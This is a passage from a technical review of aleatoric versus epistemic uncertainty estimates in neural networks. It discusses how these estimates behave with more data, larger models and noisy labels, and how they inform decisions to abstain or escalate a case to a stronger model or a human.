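| 40,000 | 0.026 (68%) | 0.117 (91%) |

ResNet-18, a convolutional network, improved steadily, but even with 40,000 images about two thirds of its remaining loss was reducible. The vision transformer, trained from scratch, hardly improved. So a large dataset alone doesn't make aleatoric uncertainty dominant. These photos are unusually clear, since a perfect classifier would get only 0.23% of them wrong. On more ambiguous images, aleatoric uncertainty would dominate with much less training data.

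The two estimates often behave as expected. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained models on whole datasets and on fractions of them. The average epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, while the aleatoric estimate stayed about the same.

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when the data were examples in a language model's prompt. Their method adds a question to the prompt, with answers drawn from the model's own predictions, and measures the model's remaining uncertainty about the original question. If the model behaves like a Bayesian learner, the average remaining entropy is at least as large as the aleatoric part, so any reduction in entropy must be epistemic. On a simple two-class problem, the epistemic estimate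 fell for every test input as they added examples, and fell fastest for inputs close to the examples. The aleatoric estimate stayed fairly stable and was highest at the boundary between the classes, where the labels are most random.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't report how the epistemic estimate changed with more data for the model with separate uncertainty heads. The aleatoric head's correlation with annotator disagreement barely changed, going from 0.351 to 0.361 as the training data grew from 25% to 100%. One would expect this of an aleatoric estimate, but these runs omitted the penalty on correlated estimates, and the main model reached 0.74 on the same dataset. The penalty may therefore matter more for the aleatoric head than the correlation between the two estimates suggests.

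Epistemic estimates can be badly wrong when there is very little training data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimate should fall as data is added, but it rose until the training set reached about 1,000 images and only then began to fall. Below that size, the estimates were hardly different for images the ensemble got right and images it got wrong. A policy that collects data wherever the epistemic estimate is high would then miss the cases with the least data. De Jong and colleagues' good results on the same dataset don't conflict with this, because nearly all their training sets had more than 1,000 images. The smallest was 1% of the data, or about 500 images.

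### Larger models

Fellaji and Pennerath found that, with the amount of data fixed, larger networks had lower estimated epistemic uncertainty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A larger network would be expected to have more, because more settings of its parameters fit the data. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for large networks with little data, where they expected it to peak.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages over many different internal predictors, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. Suppose that in a large population of small networks, half predict heads with certainty and half predict tails with certainty. An ensemble drawn from this population has an epistemic estimate of 1 bit because its members disagree completely. If each member is instead the average of a thousand such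 networks, every member gives heads a probability of about 0.5. Total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but nearly all of it is now classified as aleatoric because the members agree, even though no information about the coin has been added.

Kirsch proves this effect for explicit ensembles of ensembles. For wide networks it remains a hypothesis, but splitting large networks into diverse parts restored some of the missing disagreement, which gives it some support. Grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into increasingly large averages slowly reduced their ability to recognise photos of house numbers as unfamiliar. But when Kirsch widened simple networks trained on MNIST, their epistemic estimates shrank while their detection of unfamiliar images slightly improved. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hold up even when they all shrink. Shrinking scores are a greater risk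 for a policy with a fixed threshold, such as "ask for help above 0.1 bits", because an upgrade to a larger model could stop the requests for help.

A shrinking estimate can also be correct, because larger models usually do have less left to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates the two explanations by dividing a model's reducible loss into two parts. Pooling the ensemble members' predictions removes the visible part. The invisible part is the reducible loss that remains, including loss from mistakes that all members share.

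The visible and invisible parts of the loss both fell as models grew, but the invisible part fell faster. In Pythia, a family of public language models, the fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has 37% less visible loss and 48% less invisible loss. Ensembles of larger models therefore reveal a larger share of their reducible loss, even though their members disagree less. This is good evidence against a general collapse in language models. The size of the share is uncertain because nobody knows the irreducible loss of ordinary text, but at the best estimate of that loss, the visible part fell more slowly in all six series of models.

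Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that more data did little to reduce disagreement between ensemble members. In small models that predict text character by character, disagreement barely changed after the first 25 bytes of training text per parameter. A longer context had little effect beyond about 16 tokens. Shared training mattered much more. Members that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. Training only small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) on a shared model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. This fits de Jong and colleagues' finding that networks fine-tuned from the same weights hardly disagreed. The ways of building an ensemble of large models that take the least compute are thus the most likely to understate epistemic uncertainty.

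Epistemic scores based on a network's internal features also fall as the model gets larger. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, compared five sizes of the object detector YOLOv8 on videos of pedestrians. On the MOT17 dataset, the average epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.24 for the largest, while the aleatoric score stayed between 0.33 and 0.39. They take this to confirm that the epistemic score tracks model capacity.

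This interpretation is open to doubt. The epistemic score is a weighted sum of three measures of how unusual the features are, and Kumar and colleagues choose the weights separately for each model, partly to keep the score uncorrelated with the aleatoric one. The weight on inconsistency between layers is 0.78 for the smallest model and 0.34 for the largest, so the epistemic scores of 0.57 and 0.24 aren't values of the same measure. On DanceTrack, a second dataset, the aleatoric score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.18, although the videos were no less noisy for the larger model. And the aleatoric score is a Mahalanobis distance, which other researchers use to measure epistemic uncertainty. The two scores may still be useful for choosing a model, but comparing model sizes doesn't establish what they measure.

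### Noisy labels and ambiguous inputs

If two competent annotators would label the same photo differently, collecting more photos won't settle which label is right. In the images from Khorasani and colleagues' flows, the aleatoric loss was the same for every network and every amount of data. It was about 0.10 nats for a version with up to 1,000 classes, eight times as high as for the three kinds of animals. With enough data and noisy labels, almost all the total uncertainty is aleatoric, so ranking inputs by either gives nearly the same order and estimating the two parts separately adds little.

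Aleatoric estimates usually rise with label noise, as they should. When de Jong and colleagues shuffled more of the labels, the estimates rose on all four of their datasets. The rise was smaller for brain–computer interface recordings because the estimate was already high before they shuffled any labels. The curves for clothing images and CIFAR-10 were almost identical, but different methods gave clearly different values on the same data, so an aleatoric threshold tuned for one method will not necessarily work for another.

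It's less obvious what the epistemic estimate should do when labels get noisier. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric estimate. The paper treats a ratio of 0 as perfect separation and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

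The coin example shows that the right ratio depends on the formula. Suppose that after 98 flips, one coin has landed heads 49 times and another 89 times. The variance formula gives the first coin 2.8 times the epistemic uncertainty of the second and 2.8 times the aleatoric uncertainty, so the ratio is 1 even though both estimates are exactly right. The entropy formula gives both coins about 0.007 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so the ratio is close to 0. The test therefore works for mutual information, at least when data are plentiful, but it would wrongly reject a perfect variance-based estimate.

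Label noise also increases the amount of data a network needs. If half the labels are random, each one gives less information about the true pattern, so the network needs more of them to reach the same accuracy. Some rise in epistemic uncertainty after adding noise is therefore real, and a test on noisy labels alone can't distinguish that rise from an error in the estimate.

### Why confidence detects some unfamiliar inputs

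For years, researchers warned against relying on a network's confidence for out-of-distribution inputs. The reason is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, a score difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If the input's features become five times as strong, the difference becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 0.99995. A network can therefore become more confident as inputs move further from its training data.

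In benchmarks, confidence works much better than this suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They identify two causes. First, training spreads the classes evenly around the space of final features, which leaves a large low-confidence region between them. Second, a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually has few of these or has them in unusual combinations.

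A simplified formula from their paper combines the two effects. For $K$ classes,

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert z\rVert\,(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta)\big)}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the strength of the final features and $\theta$ is the angle between them and the typical direction of the nearest class. With ten classes, strong features ($\lVert z\rVert = 10$) that point exactly in a class's direction give a confidence of 0.9999. Features half as strong with a cosine of 0.5 give 0.70. The warning about stronger features still holds in this formula, but photos have a limited range of brightness, so unfamiliar ones rarely resemble magnified training images.

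Pearce and colleagues then measured why detection fails. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and tested whether the entropy of the softmax could pick out images from the other four. The average AUROC was 0.884, which is 0.116 short of a perfect score. A score based on the density of the training features raised it to 0.926, so they attribute 0.042 of the shortfall to inputs that land outside the training clusters but still get high confidence. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to familiar and unfamiliar images having the same final features, which neither score can tell apart. With a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, entropy alone reached 0.995.

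These conditions were favourable, as acknowledged in the paper. The training classes were easy to tell apart, and the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets. If the training classes overlap, a good network must give low confidence to many familiar inputs, so low confidence no longer indicates that an input is unfamiliar. A separate epistemic estimate should therefore be most useful when the data are ambiguous and some inputs are unfamiliar.

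More recent work is more critical of both kinds of score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that confidence scores test whether a prediction is uncertain and feature scores test whether an input looks atypical, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. In addition, only a few of the dimensions in feature scores help with detection, and the designer usually doesn't have the unfamiliar inputs that determine which ones help.

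Results for language models are mixed. Jayasekera and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates could distinguish one dataset's questions from another's. The epistemic estimate beat total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but its AUROC was below 0.5 in three of the six, meaning it tended to be higher for the familiar questions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had more encouraging results with ensembles, whose members disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. In their larger public models, disagreement also identified where reducible loss was high better than a single model's entropy did.

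Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from predicting errors. *Beyond the Loss Curve* measured exactly how far various changes moved the data from the original distribution. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, while adding noise to the images made it collapse at a similar distance. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature scores were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs but confidence scores were better at predicting wrong answers. If the purpose is to avoid wrong answers, rejecting every unfamiliar input can reduce accuracy by discarding cases the model would have got right.

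### Why the aleatoric estimate fails there too

Unfamiliar inputs affect the aleatoric estimate as well as the epistemic one, because a model that has little information about an input also has little information about how random its outcomes are. *Position* takes this point from Hüllermeier and colleagues. For example, before the first flip of a coin, the aleatoric estimate is 0.167, but the true value could be anything from 0 (a coin that always lands the same way) to 0.25 (a fair one). The standard deviation of the true value around the estimate is 0.075 before the first flip and 0.0035 after 49 heads and 49 tails.

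A neural network usually gives its aleatoric estimate without a margin of error. It learns to predict noise from its training inputs, and training doesn't determine what it should output for unfamiliar ones. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found aleatoric estimates unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, especially for numerical predictions, where a model could output the same variance everywhere.

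This casts doubt on an observation that Kendall and Gal took as a sign of success. They found that epistemic uncertainty rose on data unlike the training set, but aleatoric uncertainty did not. An unchanged aleatoric estimate is correct if the new data are as noisy as the old, but a network that cannot estimate the noise in the new data could produce the same result. Distinguishing these cases would require new data with a known and different level of noise.

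A policy that uses both estimates should therefore rely on the aleatoric one only where the epistemic one is low. Without that check, a rule such as "don't look for more information if the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric" is riskiest on unfamiliar inputs, where the split between the two is least reliable. The check helps only if the epistemic estimate rises on such inputs, and it doesn't always. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate was lower for photos of house numbers than for familiar images, both in large networks trained on little data and in small networks trained on a lot.

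## Accepting a prediction or abstaining

The simplest decision about a prediction is whether to use it. In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the average loss on those answers. An uncertainty score ranks the inputs so the model can abstain on the most uncertain ones first.

A second number helps here only if it separates inputs the model should answer from inputs with the same confidence that it shouldn't. Whether inputs with the same confidence differ in this way depends mainly on the loss from abstaining.

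### A fixed cost of abstaining

Suppose abstaining always costs $\varepsilon$, such as the price of scrapping a machine part instead of judging whether it is sound. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the best answer for input $x$. Answering costs $r(x)$ on average and abstaining costs $\varepsilon$, so the best policy is to abstain when

$$r(x) > \varepsilon$$

Chow's rule (1970) accepts a prediction when its expected loss, $r(x)$, is no greater than the loss from abstaining. Under zero-one loss, $r(x)$ is one minus the highest class probability, so if abstaining incurs a loss of 0.30, the model should answer when its confidence is at least 0.70. The decision does not depend on why the expected loss is high.

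Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, also give a version for a Bayesian model trained on a finite dataset $D$. The expected loss is then the total uncertainty $T(x,D)$, and the model should abstain when $T(x,D) > \varepsilon$. The argument for Chow's rule still applies because uncertainty about the model's parameters affects the expected loss only through the averaged prediction. If the loss for abstaining is fixed, total uncertainty is therefore enough to decide whether to abstain.

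That holds if the averaged prediction is right. In practice, a confidence score is at best calibrated, which means it matches accuracy only on average. Suppose a model is correct on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. On half of these inputs the members of an ensemble agree, and the model is correct on 95% of them. On the other half they disagree, and the model is correct on only 65%. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.30, a policy that uses only the confidence answers everything, with an average loss of 0.20. A policy that also uses the disagreement abstains on the second half, which lowers the average loss to 0.175.

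The second number helps in this example only because it corrects the estimate of the expected loss. A better single score would do the same, so this improvement is not evidence that the policy needs information about the source of the uncertainty.

### Abstaining when a better prediction was possible

Franc and Paplham propose a different standard, in which a model should abstain when its training data weren't good enough for the input. They compare each answer with that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true parameters $\theta$. Answering costs the difference between the two losses, and abstaining costs a fixed $\delta$. Averaged over everything the model doesn't know, the cost of answering is the expected regret

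$$E(x,D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, H(x,D)) - \ell(y, h(x,\theta))\big]$$

where $H$ is the model's answer and $h$ is the best possible one. The best policy is to abstain when $E(x,D) > \delta$. Under logarithmic loss $E$ is the mutual information, and under squared loss it is the variance of the predicted mean. Both are the usual epistemic estimates, so this derivation gives them a precise use.

The two rules disagree on inputs whose expected loss has different causes. Take two inputs with an expected loss of 0.40 each.

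| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Epistemic part | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fixed rejection cost of 0.30 | Abstain | Abstain |
| Regret threshold of 0.10 | Abstain | Answer |

Under zero-one loss, an ensemble of 18 could produce the first column if 11 members gave the predicted class a probability of 0.95 and the other seven gave it 0.05. An ensemble of ten could produce the second column if nine members gave that class about 0.62 and one gave it 0.40. The average confidence is 0.60 in both cases.

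It may seem odd to answer the second input, since the answer will be wrong 40% of the time. But the best possible predictor would be wrong 38% of the time, so whether the answer is acceptable depends on what happens after the model abstains. Because total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts, $E > \delta$ is the same condition as

$$T > A + \delta$$

where $A$ is the aleatoric part. The regret rule is therefore Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining that rises with the noise. This cost is realistic if abstaining means passing the case to somebody who predicts as well as possible, charges $\delta$, and suffers the same irreducible loss. If abstaining means scrapping the part or stopping the machine, the cost doesn't depend on the noise and the fixed rule is the right one.

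Suppose the two inputs are equally common and using this perfect fallback adds 0.10 to the loss. Answering both gives an average loss of 0.40. Passing on both gives a loss of 0.15 for the first and 0.48 for the second, an average of 0.315. Passing on only the first lowers the average to 0.275. A policy based only on confidence has to treat the two inputs alike, so it can't do better than 0.315. Using the split therefore reduces the average loss by 0.04 per case.

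Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a straight-line regression. The noise variance is $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, and the ten training inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so they lie near zero. At $x=0$ the noise variance alone is 2.66. A rule that abstains when the total variance exceeds 2 therefore abstains in the middle of the training data, and more data cannot change this. With a threshold of 1, the regret rule accepts predictions there and abstains far from the data.

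They also ran a simulation with cubic curves and training sets of different sizes, averaging over 3,000 trials. The epistemic score had the lowest average regret at every size. This was almost guaranteed, because the model had the right form, it knew the noise variance, and regret was the measure of success. The effect of dataset size is more informative. With little data, epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total, and the epistemic and total scores did almost equally well. Their rankings diverged only as the data grew, when there was less regret left to avoid.

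How much an error in the predicted probability matters also depends on the loss function. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the regret is 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss but zero under zero-one loss, because the model already picks "cat", the best answer. A policy that abstains when mutual information exceeds a threshold could reject this prediction even if the user only cares about getting the class right.

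### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may want to limit both the selective risk and the average regret on the answered inputs. A hospital, for example, might accept only a certain rate of wrong diagnoses and, within that, a smaller rate of mistakes that a better model would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for this is always a weighted average,

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$$

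where $A$ and $E$ are the true irreducible loss and the true regret. The model should answer when this score is below a threshold.

To see why, imagine that the user wants to answer as many inputs as possible. Each answer uses up some of the risk budget and some of the regret budget. Put a price $\nu_r$ on risk and a price $\nu_\gamma$ on regret, and let one more answer be worth 1. An input is then worth answering if

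$$\nu_r(A+E) + \nu_\gamma E < 1$$

Collecting terms and dividing by $2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma$ gives the weighted average, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}$$

If only the risk limit matters, $\nu_\gamma = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, which ranks inputs by total uncertainty, as in Chow's rule. If only the regret limit matters, $\lambda = 1$ and the ranking depends only on epistemic uncertainty. The weight $\lambda$ can't fall below 1/2, because every unit of regret is also a unit of risk.

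For the two inputs in the table, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives both a score of 0.20. The scores are 0.25 and 0.14 with equal prices, where $\lambda = 2/3$, and 0.35 and 0.02 at $\lambda = 1$. So whenever the regret limit has any effect, the model should abstain on the first input before the second.

Once the limits are fixed, though, the best policy again uses a single number. The system's builder needs both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to compute that number, but the policy needs them separately only if the limits change between uses.

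The theorem is about the true components, which datasets rarely reveal. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people labelled each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 30 of 50 people label an image "cat", the researchers take the true probability of "cat" to be 0.6. A model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 has an irreducible loss of 0.67 nats and a regret of 0.31 nats. They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, on a set of face photos with many guesses of each person's age, and on eight specialised image datasets from the DCIC collection, with subjects such as plankton and tree species.

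On CIFAR-10H, the true irreducible loss and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87 under logarithmic loss. This supports de Jong and colleagues' objection to treating correlated estimates as a failure. The total loss and the regret had an even higher correlation of 0.99, so sorting by either gave almost the same order and a second number could add very little.

This is partly due to how the networks were trained. They learned from one label per image, which teaches a network to be confident even about ambiguous images, so regret is probably highest on the images with the most irreducible loss. The DCIC results fit this explanation. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on the full spread of labels instead, the regret's median share of the loss fell from 59% to 37%, and its correlation with the total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. Better training labels make the two components easier to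 tell apart, but they also leave less regret to detect.

The names of the estimates were also a poor guide to which one to use for a given task. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one at finding inputs with high regret for thirteen of the fourteen methods, though many of the differences were small. For deep ensembles, the error was 0.45 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.48 with the epistemic one, on a scale where 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one. Someone who ignored the aleatoric estimate in order to minimise regret would still usually have done slightly worse.

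Total loss and regret clearly differed on two of the DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far its estimates were from the best possible trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret. The best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% closer to these trade-offs than the best single estimate on Pig, and 9% closer on Treeversity#6 (medians over the methods). Even these figures overstate the benefit of combining the estimates, because the weights were fitted to the test images and the options included each estimate alone, so the best weighted sum could not do worse than the best single estimate.

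The remaining distances were large, at 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6, where 1 again means a random order, so better estimates could still make the split useful on such data. One method already gained 22% on Treeversity#6, which is above the median. On a third dataset, QualityMRI, every method gained at least 25%. Total loss and regret were almost unrelated there, and in theory the split helps most when that is the case. But repeating the experiment with another random seed completely changed the ranking of methods by regret, so this result is too unstable to rely on.

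### Confidence as a detector of errors

Most systems that abstain do so to avoid wrong answers. The usual baseline for this is the softmax confidence of a single network. It requires no extra computation, and researchers have spent years trying to outperform it.

A small recent test shows that an additional score can even do harm. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 93% accuracy and compared how well several scores ranked its mistakes. One score was the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of the predicted class. Others combined the scores using logistic regression fitted to 1,000 further images.

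| Score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 |
| Confidence, entropy and feature distance | 0.881 |

Adding the distance made the combined score clearly worse. An ideal policy can ignore a useless number, but this combination was learned from data, and only 76 of the 1,000 images were misclassified. Logistic regression also maximises the likelihood of the labels, which doesn't necessarily produce the best ranking of the errors.

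Gogulapati also chose thresholds that guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on accepted images, with 95% confidence across all 315 rules under comparison. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, entropy accepted 85% of the test images and the three-score combination accepted 81%. With 250 labelled images, neither the distance nor the three-score combination could meet the guarantee. By the formula Gogulapati used, a rule needs at least 171 accepted images if it makes no errors on them, and more if it makes any, so a few mistakes near the top of the ranking are enough for it to fail. When labelled data are scarce, adding a weak second score can therefore leave the system unable to give any guarantee.

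These results come from one network, one random seed and a deliberately simple distance measure. But they agree with the larger comparisons that Gogulapati cites, in which simple confidence was hard to beat once the classifier was well trained. They also fit the *probly* benchmark, in which a single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstaining on ImageNet.

Evidential networks were meant to improve on softmax classifiers by also estimating how much evidence supports each prediction. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of a simplified evidential network. If $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, then $\alpha_i = e^{z_i}$ can be treated as the evidence for that class, and dividing it by the total evidence gives the softmax probability. The paper also proves that the simplified training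 loss approaches the original evidential loss as the evidence grows. On a dataset of spoken commands, the simplified networks, including softmax, abstained about as well as the original evidential networks.

But softmax training doesn't determine the amount of evidence, because adding 1 to every raw score multiplies the total evidence by about 2.7 without changing the probabilities or the loss. So the comparable results suggest that abstaining on familiar data doesn't require an epistemic estimate. They aren't evidence that softmax has a hidden one.

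Confidence scores can still be improved, but Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* why recalibrating them is often not enough. If a correction maps every confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 and every 0.8 to 0.7, the probabilities may become more accurate, but the inputs stay in the same order, so the model still answers the same ones at a given coverage. To make fewer mistakes without answering less often, the model must rank the inputs better.

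Rabanser derives a single confidence score from the history of training. The method saves copies of the network during one training run and measures how much their predictions disagree with the final network's. An input whose predicted class kept changing late in training is more likely to be misclassified. Rabanser reports state-of-the-art selective prediction from this method, without training a full ensemble. Disagreement is usually a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but the policy receives only one score, and that score is useful because it predicts errors better.

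For familiar inputs and a fixed penalty for abstaining, then, confidence remains the strongest baseline, and most of the methods that outperform it use a better single score rather than separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

### When some inputs are unfamiliar

Chow's rule changes when some inputs come from outside the training distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct answer for a picture of a cactus, so the expected loss computed from its class probabilities is meaningless for that picture. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best policy for a mixture of inputs from inside and outside the training distribution.

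Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let $p_\text{in}(x)$ and $p_\text{out}(x)$ be the densities of the two kinds. Abstaining on a familiar input costs $a$. Answering an unfamiliar one costs $b$ more than abstaining on it. Compared with abstaining, answering therefore changes the cost by $r(x) - a$ if the input is familiar and by $b$ if it isn't. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are, the model should answer when

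$$r(x) + b\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_\text{out}(x)}{p_\text{in}(x)} \le a$$

Suppose 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 1. Two inputs each have a confidence of 0.9, so $r(x)$ is 0.1 for both. If the density ratio is 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second, the left side is 0.16 for the first and 0.66 for the second. The model should answer the first and abstain on the second, although their confidence is the same. A second number is therefore useful even when the penalty for abstaining is fixed.

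*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule. This rule reduces to Chow's rule when the only danger is a wrong answer on familiar inputs, and to pure density-based rejection when the only aim is to catch unfamiliar ones.

The second number here is a ratio of input densities, which differs from the epistemic part of the standard decomposition. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, but the density ratio doesn't. In their benchmark, how well methods ranked at finding regret was almost unrelated to how well they ranked at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the training set and 0.04 for very different ones. High mutual information may accompany a high density ratio, but it's only an indirect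 sign of one.

A feature-based score can also contain information that confidence lacks. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each raw class score as a weighted sum of the internal features. The ResNet-18 in Gogulapati's experiment has 512 features and ten classes, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any class score. Two images that differ only in these directions get the same confidence. *CORE* (2026) uses this leftover part of the features to detect unfamiliar inputs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scores from the part that the classifier uses overlapped for familiar and unfamiliar images, while scores from the leftover part separated them.

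Franc and colleagues first tested how much the second score improves abstention on an artificial one-dimensional problem in which they knew the true expected loss and density ratio. The model had to answer at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The expected loss alone couldn't meet both limits. With the density ratio alone, the model met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it answered, and the best combination of the two scores reduced this to 13.3%.

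With real images and estimated scores, the gains were smaller. The experiment used CIFAR-10 for training and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and combined confidence with the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. Distance alone was better than confidence on both measures, and adding confidence to it helped little. When the model had to answer 80% of familiar images, the error rate on these was 0.68% with confidence, 0.67% with distance and 0.65% with both. For telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.871 with confidence and 0.896 with distance, and combining the two didn't raise it further.

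Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their policy answers only if the confidence passes one threshold and a score for unfamiliarity passes another. They count every answer to an unfamiliar image as an error and average the error rate over all levels of coverage. The table gives this average for the best of the many scores they tried.

| Familiar data and kind of unfamiliar images | Confidence | Best single score | Best pair |
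|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 20.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 36.8% | 33.6% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, similar images | 24.1% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, very different images | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% |

The pairs of scores helped more when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, such as digits or textures for a network trained on photos of objects. The gains were smaller when the images were similar to the training set, though still noticeable on ImageNet. Confidence was a strong single score throughout.

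The comparison favours the pairs because the measure uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. A policy can always switch off one of the thresholds, so a pair can't score worse than either of its members. The best single score in the first row also combines softmax entropy with a measure of the features, and it is only 0.2 percentage points behind the best pair. As with the limits on risk and regret, most of the benefit can come from combining two sources of information into one number before the policy is applied.

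In one fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds before seeing the test data, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. They then tested the policy with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high when the model answers most familiar images and most of its answers are correct.

| Score | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the test data |
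|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Unfamiliarity score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair of scores kept an advantage of 1.6 points over confidence when the thresholds came from different data, so fitting the thresholds to the test set doesn't fully explain the gain. But choosing the right thresholds mattered more than adding the second score. Confidence with the right threshold reached 27.2, better than the pair with thresholds chosen for the wrong kind of unfamiliar image. This follows from the theory, since the best policy depends on $p_\text{out}$ and $\pi$, and a designer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect has to guess both.

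## Escalating to a stronger model or a human

Instead of dropping a difficult case, a small language model can pass it to a larger one, and an image classifier can pass it to a radiologist. Escalation takes money or time, and it only helps if the stronger model or the human predicts better on that case. It can remove at most the reducible part of the first model's loss, so escalation is a natural use for an epistemic estimate.

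### Three actions and their costs

Peale and colleagues consider a policy that can predict, escalate or abstain. They assume at first that the stronger predictor knows the true outcome probabilities. Let $A$ be an input's irreducible loss and $E$ its reducible loss. Predicting with the weak model costs both, escalating replaces $E$ with a fixed fee $\alpha$, and abstaining costs a fixed penalty $\beta$:

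$$\text{predict: } A+E \qquad\quad \text{escalate: } A+\alpha \qquad\quad \text{abstain: } \beta$$

The best policy takes the action with the lowest expected loss. As in the regret rule, escalating has a lower expected loss than predicting when $E > \alpha$, because $A$ cancels. Abstaining has a lower expected loss than escalating when $A > \beta - \alpha$, and than predicting when $A + E > \beta$, which is Chow's rule again. A policy therefore needs only the epistemic part $E$ if it can only predict or escalate, only the total $A + E$ if it can only predict or abstain, and both $A$ and $E$ if it can take all three actions.

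The two inputs from the discussion of abstention, each with an expected loss of 0.40, show the difference. The table uses penalties of 0.10 for escalating and 0.30 for abstaining.

| | Mostly epistemic input | Mostly aleatoric input |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss $A$ | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Reducible loss $E$ | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Cost of predicting | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cost of escalating | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.30 | 0.30 |
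| Best action | Escalate | Abstain |

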